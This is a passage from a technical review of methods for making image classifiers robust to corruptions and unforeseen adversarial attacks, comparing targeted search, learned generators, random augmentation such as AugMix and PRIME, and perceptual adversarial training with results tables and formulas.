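On CIFAR-10-C, AdA alone does worse than either random method, and adding it to both of them removes only 0.16 points of error. On ImageNet-C it lowers error by seven points, but most of that gain comes from digital corruptions, where the average error falls from 59.1% to 44.3%. The errors on noise and blur fall by only two to three points each, and the error on weather corruptions stays at about 45%. The digital corruptions include pixelation and JPEG compression, and two of the image networks were built for compression and one for sharpening, so the generated changes may resemble those test corruptions. AdA also takes more compute than the random methods, because every search runs backwards through the image network several times.

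The results depend heavily on the choice of generator. The sharpening network raised accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures from 91.2% to 93.4%, while one of the compression networks lowered it to 75.2% and hardly changed the error on corrupted pictures. That network leaves grid-like patterns in its output and removes fine detail. Losing fine detail is a severe distortion in a picture only 32 pixels wide, and Calian and colleagues suspect that it caused the poor results.

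They also prove that an idealised AdA reaches the lowest possible error as the training set grows, provided that every change the generator can make preserves the label and that its range includes every corruption in the test. A classifier that correctly labels the worst generated version of each picture also labels the milder ones correctly, and by assumption these include the test corruptions. To see how far the second condition holds, they searched for weight changes that would turn clean pictures into each of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. The sharpening network came close for most of them (an average SSIM of 0.91) but not for brightness or snow. A generator's range therefore also has gaps, and nobody has listed the corruptions it covers.

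### Learning corruptions from pairs of pictures

AdA trains on the images that a slightly damaged image network produces. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, instead train a generator on pairs of pictures, one clean and one corrupted. The generator is a conditional variational autoencoder with three parts. An encoder receives both pictures and summarises their difference as a short list of numbers, the code $z$. A decoder $g$ receives the clean picture and the code, and tries to reproduce the corrupted picture. A third network receives only the clean picture and predicts which codes are likely, and training keeps the encoder's codes close to that prediction.

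After training, every code within a chosen distance $\epsilon$ of the centre of the predicted range gives one altered version of the picture, and together they form the perturbation set:

$$S(x)=\{\,g(z,x):\|z\|\le\epsilon\,\}.$$

Adversarial training can then search the codes for the version of the image with the highest loss. Moving gradually from one code to another turns fog into defocus blur and then into pixelation, so the set also contains intermediate images that were not in the training pairs. Wong and Kolter prove that if the autoencoder trains well, the set contains a close approximation of each corrupted example. This result applies only to corruptions like those in the training pairs.

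They trained the generator on 12 corruptions of CIFAR-10 at the highest severity, and held out three more, one each from the blur, weather and digital families:

| Training | Clean pictures | 12 training corruptions | 3 held-out corruptions | Worst of the learned set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 10.1% |
| Directly on the corrupted pictures | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 17.8% |
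| Random samples from the generator | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 43.4% |
| Worst samples from the generator | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 55.6% |

Training with the generator beats direct training by roughly 3 to 5 points on the first three measures, including the held-out corruptions. Random samples from the generator provide almost all of that gain. Searching for the worst samples adds 0.3 points on the held-out corruptions and loses 0.2 points on the training corruptions. The search clearly helps only in the last column, where the test images come from the same generator as the training images.

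The gain may have arisen because direct training used only the highest severity, while the generator also produces milder versions. The four-point difference on clean pictures fits this explanation. Training directly on corruptions of mixed severity, without a generator, would test it. The held-out corruptions were also related to the training ones, so they are new types only in a narrow sense.

The advantage disappeared in a second experiment that used real lighting. Wong and Kolter took photographs of about a thousand scenes, each under 25 different lights, and trained networks to label the material at every pixel. Training directly on the photographs reached 45.2% accuracy under varied lighting, compared with 41.5% for training on random samples from the generator and 41.7% for training on its worst ones. Adversarial training did better only under the worst lighting the generator could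 produce (35.4% compared with 27.1%). A learned generator can be a poor substitute for real examples of a change when those are plentiful.

### Naming the attributes in advance

An engineer may have no corrupted examples but still know roughly which attributes will vary. The method in *Attribute-Guided Adversarial Training for Robustness to Natural Perturbations*, by Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues, needs only the names of those attributes, such as an object's size or material. A generator changes them in the training pictures. The search rewards edits that move far from the original, both in the attributes and in the classifier's internal features, and penalises edits that change the classifier's answer. The aim is to find unfamiliar pictures that the classifier can still label, which is milder than looking for failures.

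Their main test uses computer-drawn pictures of a single block, and the classifier has to name its colour. In the harder version, the metal and rubber training blocks all stand in the northern half of the scene and the test blocks in the southern half. Standard training scored 59.9%, the best competing method that alters pixels 65.5%, and attribute-guided training 69.5%. Only the position is new in this test, since training includes both materials but neither southern position, though Gokhale and colleagues describe the split as one of combinations of material and position. Their generator was trained on the same pictures, so it had no southern blocks to learn from either, which may be why accuracy remained so far below the 99.97% on familiar positions.

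The same experiment contains the clearest case of label drift in this literature. The generator had trained only on pictures of a single block. When Gokhale and colleagues increased the reward for novelty, it drew several blocks of different colours in one picture, so no single colour was the correct label.

For CIFAR-10-C, a simple formula for blur and noise replaced the learned generator. Average accuracy at the highest severity rose from 66.4% to 72.3%. The test includes blur and noise, but accuracy also rose on the weather corruptions, from 70.6% to 77.8%, although the training had included none of them.

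### Searching a latent space and asking people for labels

If a generator can change what a picture shows, people can check the result. In *Defuse*, Slack, Kenthapadi and Rauschmayr trained a variational autoencoder on the classifier's training pictures. It encodes each picture as 10 or 15 numbers, a point in the latent space, and decodes any such point into a picture. Defuse adds a little noise to the numbers for a training picture, decodes the result, and keeps the new picture if the classifier no longer gives the original label.

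A clustering algorithm then groups the suspected failures by their position in the latent space. For MNIST, it found 44 groups. Slack and colleagues drew ten pictures from each group and asked five people to label each picture. They counted a group as a failure region if the majority label contradicted the classifier on more than half of its ten pictures, which left 19 regions. Each region then received a single label, so people judged a few hundred pictures instead of many thousands. The researchers then trained the classifier further on its original data plus 256 new pictures from each region.

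| Data | Failure regions, before | Failure regions, after | Ordinary test, before | Ordinary test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 29.1% | 96.4% | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| SVHN house numbers | 31.2% | 99.9% | 93.2% | 92.8% |
| German traffic signs | 27.8% | 85.6% | 98.7% | 97.7% |

The large gains in the failure regions were measured on test pictures from the same decoder and the same cluster as the training pictures. For house numbers and traffic signs, Slack and colleagues also shrank the spread of the samples to a hundredth of the cluster's spread, so that each region would contain only one class. The test pictures must then be close to copies of the training ones, so a score of 99.9% on them is little evidence that the classifier can handle new failures. On ordinary traffic signs, the error rate rose from 1.3% to 2.3%.

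Some of the failures may also have been reasonable disagreements about the label. On average, only 66.6% of annotators chose the majority label for house numbers in the failure regions, compared with 83.2% for the other suspected failures. If a third of people disagree with the majority about a digit, it is hard to call a different answer from the classifier a mistake. Human labelling catches clear cases of drift, but a search for failures also collects ambiguous images.

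### Repairing failures on rare content

Researchers have mostly used text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions, to fix classifier failures on objects that are rare in the training data, rather than failures on corrupted images. For example, a classifier may mislabel a pink fabric handbag, even in a sharp, well-lit photograph, because it was trained on very few of them. Failing on a blurred picture of an ordinary handbag is a separate problem that needs different training images, since clean pictures of pink handbags contain no blur and blurred pictures of black leather ones contain no pink fabric.

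*SafeFix* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repaired classifiers in this way on two tasks. One was to detect from a photograph of a face whether the person is wearing lipstick. A large vision-language model, which takes pictures and text, proposes attributes that might matter, such as hair colour, and a second model answers questions about them for every picture. SafeFix flags a value such as "red hair" if it occurs in fewer than 5% of the pictures and the classifier's accuracy on it is more than one point below average.

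SafeFix makes new pictures by giving the image generator soft outlines extracted from a training photograph and a description of the flagged attributes, such as red hair, brown skin and a sad expression. The outlines are meant to preserve the rest of the face, and the new picture keeps the photograph's label. Another vision-language model then checks whether each attribute is present and whether the label still holds. About 70% to 80% of the pictures pass. In one failure that Xu and colleagues show, the generator turned the background red instead of the hair.

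Adding 1,000 such pictures to 80,000 real ones and retraining raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 classifier from 90.68% to 91.69%. Pictures generated from plain text descriptions, with no outlines and no filter, raised it to 90.93%. Adding only the filter brought that to 91.15%, and adding only the outlines brought it to 91.35%, so both guards against drift seem to help. On a second task with ten kinds of object, 100 generated pictures raised overall accuracy from 71.81% to 74.08% and accuracy on pink objects from 69.90% to 74.76%.

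The percentages for the rare groups are based on few examples. For pink objects, the number of correct answers rose from 72 to 77 out of 103. After Xu and colleagues added 10,000 generated pictures to the lipstick data, the classifier labelled 567 of the 621 red-haired validation faces correctly, up from 559. Accuracy rose by 1.3 points for this group, which the pictures were meant to help, and by about one point for all faces.

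Xu and colleagues tested whether the diagnosis matters. Yellow and red hair were both rare, but their second classifier, CLIP, was error-prone only on yellow hair. Adding yellow-haired faces raised accuracy on that group by 5.14 points, while adding red-haired faces lowered accuracy on red-haired faces by 0.81 points. This favours targeting, but the drop for red hair amounts to only five of 621 faces. Adding red-haired faces also raised CLIP's overall accuracy about as much as adding yellow-haired faces did, so the general improvement did not depend on the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues also used the same validation pictures to find the failures and measure the improvements, and a group that scored badly partly by chance will tend to score better after any retraining. They ran no tests with blur, noise or other corruptions.

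### Diagnosis against balanced sampling

*Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Krisanu Sarkar, 2026) allows a cleaner comparison because it builds the causes of failure into the training data. It trains a classifier to tell three simple shapes apart, using pictures in which each shape always appears at certain horizontal positions and only 5 of 40 orientations occur. The classifier can therefore use position as a shortcut, and it never sees the other 35 orientations in training.

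Sarkar finds such faults by grouping test pictures by one factor at a time and dividing the variation in loss between the groups by the variation within them. A large value of this ratio, $F$, means that the classifier's errors depend on that factor. The method found both planted faults. Training on 3,000 pictures chosen to correct them raised accuracy from 49.9% to 79.0%, but the same number drawn at random from all positions and orientations raised it to 82.4–85.1%.

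Sarkar treats the random samples as an ideal reference because they come from the full balanced range. But anyone whose generator has a control for each factor can sample from that range without first diagnosing the classifier's failures. The experiment therefore narrows the use of targeting to cases where there are too many factors to cover evenly or where an engineer wants to know why the classifier fails.

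Correcting one fault can also change the pattern of the others. In a second experiment, Sarkar trained a network to label every pixel of computer-drawn scenes and penalised it for responding to changes in background or light direction. The ratio for background fell from 89.8 to 9.8, but the ratio for camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5. Sarkar suggests that the network began relying on one irrelevant cue instead of another. However, the ratio is relative, and the network's overlap with the correct labelling rose from 0.948 to 0.998. The large value therefore describes how a very small remaining error was distributed.

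### Labels and textures from diffusion models

SafeFix requests images with rare attributes but doesn't use the classifier while generating them. *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) introduces RiskyDiff, which does. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until a picture remains. At each step, RiskyDiff adjusts the unfinished picture in the direction that raises the classifier's loss.

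That is also the direction in which the label is most likely to drift. The easiest way to stop a classifier from answering "cat" is to draw something that is less like a cat. RiskyDiff therefore adds a second term to the score that guides each step:

$$\hat S=\ell\big(f(\hat x),y\big)+\lambda\,h(\hat x)\cdot y_{\text{text}}.$$

The first term is the classifier's loss on $\hat x$, the current estimate of the finished picture. The second measures how well $\hat x$ matches the category's name, according to CLIP, which represents pictures and text as comparable lists of numbers. On ImageNet categories, a ResNet-50 classifier mislabelled 71.5% of RiskyDiff's pictures, against 65.1% and 12.5% for two earlier methods. These figures mean little without the check on labels, because an error rate doesn't distinguish hard pictures of cats from pictures that no longer show a cat. The check relies on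 another learned model, so a wrong label passes if CLIP and the generator represent a category wrongly in the same way.

Better-looking pictures do not solve the problem of artefacts. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) generated 100,000 pictures with each of 13 text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025, covering 200 ImageNet categories. They trained classifiers on the generated pictures alone and tested them on real photographs. When the prompts contained only the category names, classifiers trained on pictures from newer models performed worse, although those models produce more realistic pictures and follow prompts more closely.

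To find out why, they repeated the training on depth maps, which keep the shapes in a picture but remove colour and texture. The gap between real and generated training data narrowed, but it remained wide for a classifier that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and so depended on texture. Fine detail was affected more than coarse structure, and the newer generators also produced less varied pictures. SafeFix is less exposed to these faults because it mixes its generated pictures with many more real ones, takes outlines from photographs and uses one of the oldest generators in the comparison. But blur and noise also disturb texture and fine detail, so a classifier that learns these from generated pictures could become worse at handling corruption, though neither study measured this.

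### Imitating attacks that people have made

*Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues, 2023) studied text classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another passage, contradicts it, or neither. Sinha and colleagues trained a text generator on about 17,000 examples that people had written to fool a classifier, then trained the classifier on both the originals and the generator's imitations. They tested it on later human-written attacks that played no part in building the generator, a test that image studies usually lack. On the next round of attacks, accuracy rose from 32.5% to 43.4% with a method that steers each imitation towards its intended label. On the round after that, it rose from 29.4% to 40.2% with plain imitation. The starting figures are no better than guessing among the three answers. Swapping individual words in the known attacks, a common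 automatic method, lowered accuracy on the next round to 27.9%. Only 39 of the 100 plain imitations that Sinha and colleagues checked had the correct label, so label drift did less harm than one would expect. However, the later attacks had already been written, so no attacker could respond to the improved classifier.

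## The case for random variety instead of targeted failures

The methods in the last two sections mostly use computing time to find where a classifier fails. Some researchers argue that this is unnecessary because a network trained on varied enough distortions becomes insensitive to distortion in general. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) also warn in *AugMix* that a network trained on a fixed set of corruptions tends to memorise them and then fail on others. Training that doesn't use the classifier's failures avoids the risk of overfitting to them.

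### Three ways to produce variety

AugMix edits pictures with simple operations such as rotating, shifting and posterising (reducing the number of colour levels). It draws one to three operations at random and applies them one after another, which makes a chain. It runs three chains on the same photograph $x$, averages the results with random weights $w_i$, and blends the average with the original in a random proportion $m$:

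$$x_{\text{aug}}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x).$$

Long chains can distort a picture beyond recognition. Blending keeps the result fairly close to the original and still allows a lot of variety.

AugMix also penalises inconsistent predictions. Each training step uses the photograph and two altered versions of it, and minimises

$$L(p_{\text{orig}},y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{orig}};p_1;p_2).$$

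Here each $p$ is the network's list of probabilities for the possible labels of one of the three pictures, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JS, measures how far the three predictions are from their average, and is zero if all three are the same. If the network gives "school bus" a probability of 90% for the original but 40% for an altered version, the penalty pushes the two predictions closer together. Only the prediction for the original is compared with the correct label $y$.

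Hendrycks and colleagues measured what each part contributes. On CIFAR-10-C, one network had an error rate of 26.9% after standard training. Random chains of edits alone reduced this to 17.0%, mixing the chains to 13.1%, and adding the penalty to 11.2%. On ImageNet-C, where errors are relative to AlexNet's, random edits alone lowered the error from 80.6% to 76.1%, while the full method lowered it to 68.4%. Random edits therefore account for nearly two-thirds of the gain on CIFAR-10-C but just over a third on ImageNet-C.

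The study that introduced AugMix also compares random edits with AutoAugment, which searches for the edits that most improve a network's performance on its task. Random edits did better on CIFAR-10-C (17.0% against 23.9%) but worse on ImageNet-C (76.1% against 72.7%).

Like AdA, DeepAugment (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020, *The Many Faces of Robustness*) passes each photograph through a network that returns a picture, but it damages the network at random instead of searching for the most harmful change. It sets weights to zero, reverses their signs or transposes them, and also distorts the signals passing between layers. It uses two networks, one that compresses and rebuilds pictures and one that sharpens low-resolution ones. Each produces a distorted copy of the whole training set, and the classifier trains on both copies and the originals.

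The image network does not need to be trained. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried one with a random design and random weights, and tested the classifier on paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects. The error rate was 63.9% with standard training, 57.8% with DeepAugment's two trained networks, and 57.6% with the random network. DeepAugment also reduced the error rate on 1,000 real blurry photographs from 58.7% to 54.2%. But it did not help classifiers trained on North American shopfronts to label French ones, where the error rate was 56.7% with standard training and 59.1% with DeepAugment.

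Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021), in *PRIME*, replaced the hand-picked edits with three families of random transformation. Spectral transformations pass the picture through a small random filter, spatial ones shift its pixels along a smooth random field, and colour ones remap its colour values. To decide how to draw from each family, they use the principle of maximum entropy. Among all the distributions $\mu$ that meet some stated constraints, such as an average strength and a degree of smoothness, they take the one with the largest

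$$H(\mu)=-\int \mu(f)\log\mu(f)\,df,$$

where $f$ is a transformation. This is the distribution that assumes the least beyond the constraints. For the colour family, it leads to

$$\gamma(x)=x+\sum_{n=1}^{K}\beta_n\sin(\pi n x),\qquad \beta_n\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),$$

where $x$ is a colour value between 0 and 1, $K$ controls the smoothness and $\sigma$ the strength. The sines are zero at both ends of the scale, so black stays black and white stays white while the values between them shift. PRIME then chains and mixes its transformations much as AugMix does.

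All three methods improved a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C without reducing its accuracy on clean pictures, which was 76.1% after standard training:

| Method | Relative error, standard training | Relative error, with the method | Clean accuracy, with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix (2019) | 80.6% | 68.4% | 77.6% |
| DeepAugment (2020) | 76.7% | 60.4% | 76.7% |
| PRIME (2021) | 76.7% | 57.5% | 77.0% |

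The methods also work together. Adding AugMix to DeepAugment lowered the relative error to 53.6%, and adding PRIME instead lowered it to 51.3%.

Unlike failures found by search, random distortions do not go out of date as the network learns. Modas and colleagues reached 88.8% accuracy under corruption when they made four altered copies of each CIFAR-10 picture before training, compared with 89.3% when they made new ones throughout training. Gao and colleagues lost far more accuracy when they searched for failures only once, though the two tests differ in other ways.

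### Plain noise and worst-case noise

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, compared random and targeted training on the same kind of distortion. They continued training a pretrained ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise (an independent random change to each pixel value) added to half the pictures in each batch. Earlier studies had found that such training did little to protect against other corruptions. Rusak and colleagues found that its effect depends heavily on the strength of the noise. The best standard deviation was about 0.5, which is very heavy noise when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

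They then looked for the most harmful noise. Ordinary adversarial training was no use for this purpose: a ResNet-50 trained that way labelled 29.1% of ImageNet-C pictures correctly, compared with 39.2% for a standard one, and its accuracy in fog was only 5.8%. They therefore limited the search to noise that affects each pixel independently. A small generator $g$ turns random numbers $z$ into noise and trains against the classifier:

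$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[L(\theta,\,x+g_\phi(z),\,y)\big].$$

The noise generator never receives the image, so it has to learn a noise distribution that makes the classifier fail on images in general. The total amount of noise is fixed, so the generator can only change how the noise is spread, for example by making a few large changes instead of many small ones. Half of each training batch stays clean, 30% gets noise from the current generator, and 20% gets noise from earlier versions of the generator so that the classifier stays robust to them.

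These are the accuracies on ImageNet-C, with and without its three noise corruptions:

| Training | All 15 corruptions | The 12 that are not noise |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| AugMix | 48.3% | 50.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Adversarial noise | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| Adversarial noise with small patterns, plus stylised pictures | 52.6% | 50.6% |

Training on plain Gaussian noise raised accuracy by 10.2 points, slightly more than AugMix did. But Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions, and two others are closely related to it. On the remaining 12, the gain was 4.8 points, 3.3 less than with AugMix. That gain is still evidence against the claim that networks merely memorise the corruption they train on. The 2016 blur study that Hendrycks and colleagues cite for that claim also found some carry-over between types of blur.

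Adversarial noise added 1.7 points across all 15 corruptions and 0.6 across the 12. The smaller gain may only reflect which generator Rusak and colleagues selected. They tried generators of five sizes, which scored between 46.6% and 47.7% on the 12 corruptions and averaged 47.1%, the same as plain Gaussian noise. They also chose the strength of the Gaussian noise by its results on ImageNet-C. On MNIST-C, a set of corrupted handwritten digits, training with either kind of noise reached 92.4%.

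The search did help a lot against noise itself. A newly trained generator needed three times as much noise to make the network misclassify a typical picture if the network had been trained on adversarial noise instead of Gaussian noise. With Wong and Kolter's learned corruptions, the search also helped mainly against distortions from the same generator.

Even the adversarial method relied on variety. Without the noise from earlier generators, its accuracy fell to 48.9% on all corruptions and 46.5% on the 12, below plain Gaussian noise on both. The best result in the table also came from adding randomly stylised pictures, a different kind of distortion, to noise whose neighbouring pixels could vary together.

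### How different the distortions need to be

Adding more types of distortion helps only if they are different enough. In *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023) compared single types of random noise with sets of several types. Each type limits the total change to a picture in a different way, such as with the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ limits used for attacks. When training on a set, they randomly chose one type and one strength for every group of eight pictures. They call these sets "combinations", but no picture receives more than one type of noise.

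Their error rates for one network on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, were:

| Training | Clean pictures | All 19 corruptions | The 15 that are not noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.2% | 51.3% | 46.2% |
| Best single type of noise | 26.4% | 43.1% | 44.2% |
| Three types | 26.0% | 39.3% | 41.8% |
| Nine types | 27.5% | 39.7% | 41.9% |

Networks trained on sets of noise types did better than networks trained on a single type, but nine types did no better than three. Siedel and colleagues explain that many of the types overlap, because similar limits produce similar noise. The sets also used ten strengths of each type, while each single-type network used only one, so part of the gain may come from varying the strength. Varying the strength does not always help, though. Rusak and colleagues also trained on five strengths of Gaussian noise, and accuracy on the 12 other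 corruptions was 45.2%, two points lower than with one strength. This may be because all five were weaker than the best single strength.

The benefit shrinks on harder data and when combined with other augmentation. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small pictures, training on three types lowered the error on corruptions other than noise by only 0.7 points. When Siedel and colleagues added the same set to AugMix on CIFAR-100, the error over all corruptions fell from 37.9% to 34.5%, but the error on corruptions other than noise stayed at about 36%.

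PRIME's families of transformations differ more from each other, and combining them helps more. On corrupted pictures from 100 ImageNet categories, standard training reached 49.7% accuracy. Spectral transformations alone raised this to 64.1%, colour alone to 59.9% and spatial alone to 53.8%, while all three together raised it to 68.8%. Spectral transformations helped most with weather and digital corruptions, and colour transformations with noise.

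### Random augmentation in 2026

Ordinary training now includes much of this variety. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation*, for instance, adds TrivialAugment, which applies one random edit per picture and needs no tuning. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives recent figures for several methods. Its own method, S&D, can be added to any of them. It changes the network's first filters early in training instead of augmenting the pictures. It keeps the half of those filters whose output changes least when a picture is corrupted, and replaces the rest with flipped or rearranged copies.

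The table gives relative errors for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C̄, a later test with ten other corruptions. "Modern recipe" means stronger augmentation and better optimisation settings.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C, with S&D | ImageNet-C̄ | ImageNet-C̄, with S&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7% | 72.4% | 79.4% | 78.2% |
| AugMix | 72.8% | 68.1% | 74.8% | 75.4% |
| TrivialAugment | 70.3% | 67.7% | 75.5% | 75.7% |
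| Mixup (blends pairs of pictures) | 71.7% | 68.1% | 71.4% | 71.1% |
| Modern recipe | 66.5% | 61.5% | 66.1% | 65.0% |

AugMix gains only 3.9 points on ImageNet-C here, compared with 12.2 in its original study. Hendrycks and colleagues trained it for 180 epochs, while Yang and colleagues followed standard recipes, which may explain part of the difference. TrivialAugment is simpler than AugMix but does better on ImageNet-C, and the modern recipe beats both. S&D lowers the error on ImageNet-C in every row, but with AugMix and TrivialAugment it slightly raises the error on ImageNet-C̄. It also usually lowers accuracy on clean pictures by about a point.

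Newer networks and larger training sets have changed the comparison too. ConvNeXt-base, a larger and more recent network than ResNet-50, has a relative error of 53.6% on ImageNet-C when trained with a modern recipe. A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment reached the same figure in 2020. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) notes that large-scale pretraining can make networks substantially more robust than training from scratch. But augmentation can compete with extra data. In the DeepAugment study, pretraining a large network on about a billion Instagram pictures lowered its relative error from 66.7% to 51.7%, while DeepAugment and AugMix lowered it to 44.5% without additional photographs.

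### Designers' choices and rare failures

Even when a method picks distortions at random, someone has to choose the set it picks from. Hendrycks and colleagues removed brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness from AugMix's operations, and used no noise or blur, so that the model would not see the test corruptions in training. Rusak and colleagues point out that posterising, which AugMix still used, makes pictures look like JPEG-compressed ones. This overlap seems to have helped AugMix little, because its relative error on JPEG compression fell by 11 points, slightly less than its average improvement.

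Mixing may have created a more important overlap. With AugMix's operations but no mixing or consistency penalty, the relative errors on motion blur and zoom blur were 82% and 81%, about the same as with standard training. The full method lowered both to 66%. The penalty may account for some of the improvement, but averaging shifted copies of a picture also blurs its edges, much as motion does. Modas and colleagues found that mixing PRIME's spatial transformations can produce pictures that look just like zoom blur, and that mixing its colour transformations can imitate noise.

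They also used a separate network to measure how closely the altered pictures resembled those in ImageNet-C. On average, the nearest PRIME picture was less than half as far away as the nearest AugMix picture, which may explain PRIME's higher score. PRIME's designers set the strengths of its transformations by eye, choosing the heaviest distortion that left the content recognisable. A random method can therefore suit a benchmark without using a classifier's failures. However, augmentations of this kind do less well on corruptions that look unlike those in ImageNet-C.

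Random sampling also seldom produces any particular combination. With nine operations, AugMix uses a given ordered chain of three in about one altered picture in 729, and then dilutes it with two other chains and the original. ImageNet-C tests corruptions one at a time, so it cannot show whether a classifier fails badly on such a chain. On tests designed to find the worst combinations, the search methods of Volpi and Murino and of Gao and colleagues both beat random augmentation.

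## The case for preparing for attacks nobody has listed

Targeted search and random augmentation both alter training pictures using a set of changes that someone chose in advance. An attacker can go outside that set, where ordinary adversarial training gives little protection. A defender who expects an attack that nobody has listed can still limit how much any small change to a picture affects the network's outputs, and be ready to update the network when a new attack appears.

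### Attacks limited by visual similarity

Laidlaw and colleagues count a change as small if a person would not notice it, whether it alters pixel values, bends outlines or shifts colours. Nobody has a formula for human perception, so they use LPIPS, a distance computed from the internal signals of an image classifier. The calculation passes a picture through the network, rescales the signals in each layer so that large layers do not dominate, and joins them into one long list of numbers, $\phi(x)$. Two pictures are close if their lists are close:

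$$d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2.$$

Perceptual adversarial training limits this distance instead of the change in pixel values:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{d(\tilde x,x)\le\epsilon}L(\theta,\tilde x,y)\Big].$$

Keeping a picture exactly within the limit is slow because the distance depends on a neural network. During training, the attack instead maximises the loss minus a penalty, which is zero inside the limit and grows with the distance beyond it. Some training pictures end up slightly over the limit.

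Laidlaw and colleagues checked LPIPS against human judgement by showing people an original and an attacked picture for one second each and asking whether the two were the same. In about 14,000 answers covering seven attacks, the average LPIPS distance closely tracked how often people noticed a difference (a correlation of 0.94). Pixel distances differ widely between equally visible attacks, so a pixel limit loose enough to include spatial attacks would also allow very heavy noise. LPIPS distances are similar for equally visible attacks, so a single limit can cover several types.

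These are the accuracies on 100 ImageNet categories. The "worst of five" column counts an image as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under each of the ℓ∞, ℓ2, JPEG-based, spatial and recolouring attacks.

| Training | Clean pictures | ℓ∞ attack | Spatial attack | Worst of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against ℓ∞ attacks | 81.7% | 55.7% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
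| Against ℓ2 attacks | 75.3% | 46.1% | 22.8% | 12.3% |
| Perceptual | 72.6% | 45.0% | 51.3% | 32.5% |

Perceptual training used none of the five attacks, yet its worst-case accuracy is more than twice that of the next best method. Its accuracy on clean pictures is 16.5 points lower than that of standard training. On CIFAR-10, the version with the highest worst-case accuracy (27.8% over four attacks) was only 71.6% accurate on clean pictures. Another version reached 82.4% on clean pictures and 21.9% in the worst case. A network trained directly on the worst of the four attacks had almost the same accuracy (84.0% and 21.4%) but took about four times as long to train.

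Although the five attacks were nominally new, training had already covered much of what they do to a picture. Nearly every picture that was vulnerable to the ℓ2 or spatial attack was also vulnerable to an attack limited by LPIPS. A visible sticker in the corner of a picture is outside the threat model, even though it doesn't change the correct label.

Perceptual training also leaves networks vulnerable to some attacks within its own threat model. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with an LPIPS limit of 1 kept only 9.8% accuracy against a more thorough attack with a limit of 0.5. The fast search used in training evidently misses many of the images that fool the network.

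### Dropping the limit and keeping the penalty

Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, argue that the penalty matters more than the measure of visual similarity. Their attack has no fixed limit. It looks for the change $\delta$ that achieves

$$\max_\delta\;L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-\lambda\|\delta\|_2,$$

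where $\lambda$ sets the price of a larger change and follows the same rising schedule for every picture. Pictures that the network labels confidently receive large changes, and those it already gets wrong receive almost none. The search takes five steps, half as many as perceptual training.

A theoretical argument also supports fixing $\lambda$. At the optimum, $\lambda$ equals the rate at which the worst-case loss grows as the attacker's ℓ2 limit increases. If that rate is low, an unfamiliar attack slightly larger than the training attack can add only a little loss. But the argument covers only small differences in ℓ2 size, so it can leave out spatial attacks.

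The measured rates partly support the theory. The new method had the lowest rate of seven networks (0.38) and the highest average accuracy on unseen attacks. Ordinary ℓ∞ training had the second-lowest rate (0.63) but the second-worst accuracy on those attacks.

Azizmalayeri and Rohban tuned most of the methods to about 80% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, which makes the comparison fairer. Their method averaged 55.4% accuracy over seven unseen attacks and corruptions, compared with 49.4% for perceptual training. Two-thirds of that lead comes from the JPEG-based attack and random Gaussian noise, where ordinary ℓ2 training does almost as well as their method. Perceptual training did better on spatial attacks, with 45.3% compared with 41.6%.

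The study's "union mean" averages results over all the attacks, so it does not measure the worst case. A thorough LPIPS-limited attack reduced the new method's accuracy to 1.5%.

### Limiting how much the outputs vary

The 2022 study by Dai and colleagues defines an attack as unforeseen if $S(x)\subset T(x)$ for almost every picture $x$, where $S(x)$ is the set of altered versions of the picture that the defender trains against and $T(x)$ is the set available to the attacker. By this definition, an attack that falls inside the perceptual limit is foreseen.

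The defender can measure the loss $\hat L_S$ on the training pictures but wants a low loss $L_T$ on new pictures under the real attack. The difference has two parts:

$$L_T-\hat L_S=(L_T-L_S)+(L_S-\hat L_S).$$

The second part is the usual gap between training pictures and new ones, and the first is due to the change of threat model. Dai and colleagues bound the first part with a quantity they call variation:

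$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2\Big].$$

Here $h$ is the network up to some layer, and $N$ is a threat model. Variation is the greatest distance between the outputs for any two permitted versions of the same picture, averaged over pictures. Since $T$ contains $S$, the worst picture under each threat model lies in $T(x)$, and their outputs cannot be further apart than the variation allows. This gives

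$$L_T-L_S\le\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T),$$

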